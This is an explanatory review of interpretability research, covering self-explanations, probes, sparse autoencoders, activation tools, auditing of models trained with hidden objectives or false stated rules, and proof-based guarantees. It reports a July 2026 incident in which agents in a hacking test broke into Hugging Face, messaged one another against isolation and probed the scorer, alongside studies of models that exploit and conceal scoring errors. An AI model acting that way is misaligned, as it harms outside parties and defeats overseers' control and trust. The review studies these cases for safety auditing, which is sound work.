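Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five predictor models then predicted that model's answer for another profile from the same data that differed in at most two respects. Across 7,000 such pairs, the explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was between 11% and 37%.

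The gain from the explanations varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations.

After 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. But it swerved when the men and women switched places.

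A higher score doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. The models' own explanations were consistently more helpful, but explanations from other models provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. A plausible reason for an answer helps a predictor even when it comes from a model with no access to the target's internal states.

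In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. When language models made the predictions, explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The language models agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people in this kind of test.

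Language models can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had them predict the outputs of text classifiers on test items chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half. On several datasets, a predictor given only a task description and the class names scored above 70%. A predictor that always gave the true label would have scored 50%, so this one must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations helped little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another produced "Ph.D." and "professor", yet the predictor scored 71.2% with either.

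Hiding the class names created another problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced them with labels such as Class_0, every real explanation method did worse than one they had invented, which only names the predicted class. The invented method reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", but not how the classifier decides. The researchers recommend that every comparison include a method that deliberately leaves out how the classifier decides, and that tests cover more of the classifier's errors.

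### Features and simple probes

Researchers also use a model's internal activations to detect properties of a text, such as whether a request is harmful. A linear probe uses labelled examples to learn one weight for each entry of the activation vector. It then adds up the weighted entries and classifies the text as having the property if the total exceeds a threshold. The probe does not explain how the model works, so it is a natural baseline for methods that are supposed to.

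In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes limited to sparse-autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders as a result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. Probes using the features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the same pattern for practical uses such as lie detection.

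One likely reason is that a probe can use everything in the activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. But a probe depends on its training examples, and if they all concern cats as pets, it may miss cats in biology or in metaphors. Someone also has to decide what a probe should look for before training it, while a sparse autoencoder's features might reveal something nobody had thought of. That possible advantage matters most in an audit, where the problem is unknown.

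### Activation tools and ordinary behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. They gave a model prompts from real conversations, had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour, and let the agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, when asked to explain some code, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 replies.

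For each experiment, a predictor had to judge whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if it changed it by at most 15. The predictor received the conversation and could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

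None of the tools improved prediction. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder. More tool calls, better prompts and a different target model made no difference. Several of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, so unskilled use is an unlikely explanation.

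The tools changed the predictions, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on irrelevant edits. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Of 479 edits that mattered, only three had a description stating that one caused the other.

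In one misleading case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter, although it had judged correctly without the descriptions.

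Karvonen and colleagues also question how much such tools help researchers identify possible causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used descriptions from such a tool to trace replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. Given only an account of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 named that cause as its first guess in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 named it first in three of ten attempts and among its first three guesses in six.

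Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour improved their predictions greatly and worked better than consulting the tools. The trained models still did only about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the conversation. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B also learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own. Li and colleagues, however, had used planted hints with the same two models and found a large advantage for self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that more varied behaviour may require more training data before the advantage appears.

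The experiment has two limits. First, all of its questions can be answered without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt, for one or two dollars per investigation. The researchers chose such questions so that they could check the tools' answers, and they consider failure on them a bad sign for harder questions. Second, the tools could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods based on interventions.

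### Models with planted aims

Internal evidence has done better when researchers train a model to have a hidden objective. In an auditing game described by Marks and colleagues in 2025, a model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. This is a success for inside access, but the three successful teams could read the training data as well as the activations, so the game doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

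A simpler case involves a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Researchers read which concepts are active at the marker that opens the model's turn and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation, which is often the secret word. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this explains why the same tools failed on ordinary behaviour. Narrow training leaves a concept that seems out of place, whereas two words visible in the text caused the coding error. Finding those words among the active concepts doesn't help unless the tool also shows what they do.

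Even when a behaviour has been planted, access to a model's internals isn't always the best way to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The tools that did best overall only converse with the model, with some structure to guide the auditing agent. Tools that use internal states helped on some models. The agents often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had found, and the raw output of the internal tools was too long and noisy for them to use without several stages of filtering.

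Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) isolated the contribution of internal evidence more carefully. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as a car's price and colour, using a secret rule that depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to state their rule truthfully, some to state a false one, and some to state none. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output for the same ten, and then predicted the rest.

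| Information given to the predictor | No stated rule | True rule stated | False rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
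| A search for rules that fit the ten decisions | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The margins of error are about two percentage points. Gradients measure how strongly each fact affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and relevance patching refines the same idea. Both methods improved prediction whether or not the model told the truth. With only three decisions to learn from and no true rule to read, relevance patching added about ten percentage points. When the model did state its rule truthfully, asking for the rule worked best.

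Zhong and colleagues found that the successful tools' scores depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the rule, while the other tools' scores depended mostly on which fact it was, or on nothing the researchers could identify. A feature for "colour" may be active whenever the text mentions colour, even if the decision doesn't depend on colour.

The last row of the table shows the results for a simple program that tries out rules of the right form. It beat the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing in every column, and it nearly matched relevance patching when the model stated a false rule. The program had the advantage of being given the form of the rules, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. But its results show that some of the apparent benefit of looking inside a model can come from better use of the behavioural record.

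Identifying the right facts also didn't guarantee good predictions. For rules with four facts, relevance patching raised the score for naming the correct facts from 34% to 57%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. The predictor still lacked the thresholds, such as how high a price had to be, and the way the facts combined, and without these, knowing the correct facts may leave most of the behaviour undetermined.

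There is also a limit on how much a tool can add. Let I be the information in the tool's output about the model's next decision, beyond what the predictor can learn from the past decisions, any stated explanation and the new input. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor,

0 ≤ improvement in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

An I of 0.005 nats limits the improvement to 5 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the record already contains, both I and the improvement are zero. Real predictors can even do worse with the tool than without it, because they may misread its output, as Gemini did.

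### Proving a minimum accuracy

Testing a model on samples doesn't establish what it does on untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations to prove that small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list reach at least a certain accuracy.

If a list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. An explanation can shorten the proof. If the explanation is that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could check each pairing of a largest number with a smaller one, which takes at most 64², or 4,096, checks, and assume the worst about everything else. An incorrect explanation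 produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because every step has to hold for the actual weights.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, and more faithful explanations gave tighter ones. The main difficulty was that the explanations left out many small parts of the computation, which had no pattern a proof could summarise.

A hypothetical network shows why the unexplained parts matter so much. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead of the next-best answer by 3 points on 40% of inputs, by 1.5 on another 40%, and by 0.6 on the remaining 20%. Each unexplained part can raise or lower this lead by up to 0.1.

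| Unexplained parts | Largest possible shift | Typical shift if directions are random | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | up to 0.22 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0 | up to 0.32 | 80% |
| 20 | 2.0 | up to 0.45 | 40% |
| 40 | 4.0 | up to 0.63 | 0% |

With 20 unexplained parts, the network would probably be right almost every time, because random shifts largely cancel. Without showing that they cancel, the proof can guarantee only 40%. A better guarantee requires checking how the parts combine on particular inputs, which lengthens the proof until it is eventually as long as one that tries every input. Errors also compound when one matrix multiplies another. If an explanation describes each of four matrices to within 10%, the error in their product can reach 1.1⁴ − 1, or about 46%.

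Later work had similar limits. Wu and colleagues studied networks with only one hidden layer, and their explanation gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of them. The replacement models for large language models leave far more unexplained, across many more layers, so a useful guarantee of this kind seems far off. Testing these models on sampled inputs could still show that they predict well on average.

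### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

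Records on this scale are good evidence of what the agents did and how they worked together, but weaker evidence of why. An agent's written reasoning can omit whatever decided its action, as the hint experiments showed. The agents also read one another's messages, so 700 agents giving the same reason isn't independent evidence, because one may have proposed it and the others repeated it. The two motives also overlap, since knowing how a scorer works is useful both for understanding a test and for getting a high score without doing the task.

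Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by repeating the test many times in a sealed simulation, changing one thing at a time. In one version, the prompt would explain the scorer fully. In another, there would be no answers to steal. If METR's reading is correct, the first change should make attacks much rarer and the second should make little difference. The experiment would identify what in the situation prompted the attack, which may be enough to prevent a repeat, but not how the agents represented their goal. Agents that recognised the simulation might also behave differently in it.

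Activation tools don't rely on what the agents wrote, but Karvonen and colleagues' result gives little reason to trust a tool's description of a motive when nobody can check that description by experiment.

### Complete mechanisms or practical tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about what these results mean for their field. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, which judges methods by practical safety tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. Neel Nanda's team argued for the pragmatic approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious one in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

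The pragmatic case rests largely on the comparisons with simple baselines. Features can look meaningful, and a reconstruction can explain most of the variance, without helping anyone detect a harmful request or predict an answer. Testing them on a practical task with a measurable result shows this quickly. Researchers working on such a task can also use whatever works, including a probe, a gradient or a direct question to the model, and turn to complicated methods only when the simple ones fail.

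Supporters of the ambitious approach can answer that the tests so far have covered only partial accounts of the mechanism. A list of active features leaves out how one thing leads to another, which is what Karvonen and colleagues found missing. They suggest that activations may be inherently insufficient to support causal claims, and that recovering the causal connection may require the weights or a circuit. A probe for dishonesty works only on cases similar to its training examples, whereas a full account of how a model decides what to say should also apply to situations nobody has imagined.

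Circuit tracing was meant to supply such connections, but it didn't help in Zhong and colleagues' test. That counts against the current method more than against the goal, because the tracing relied on imperfect replacements and the predictor had to interpret its output as text. A harder problem for the ambitious approach is that partial progress may bring little benefit. In the proofs, leaving out many small parts can eliminate a guarantee, so a 90% complete account of a mechanism may be much less than 90% as useful as a complete one. Supporters need to show that a fuller account already predicts something that simpler methods don't.

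A weakness of the pragmatic approach is that its results depend on which tasks researchers choose. They can score a tool only on questions whose answers they already know, but they most need it for questions they can't otherwise answer, such as whether a model that may suspect a test is keeping quiet about it. The activation tools looked useful in tests with planted aims but useless in tests of ordinary behaviour, so a team that had run only the first kind would have wrongly expected the tools to help with the second. Results from either kind might not apply to a capable model that developed a hidden aim during normal training.
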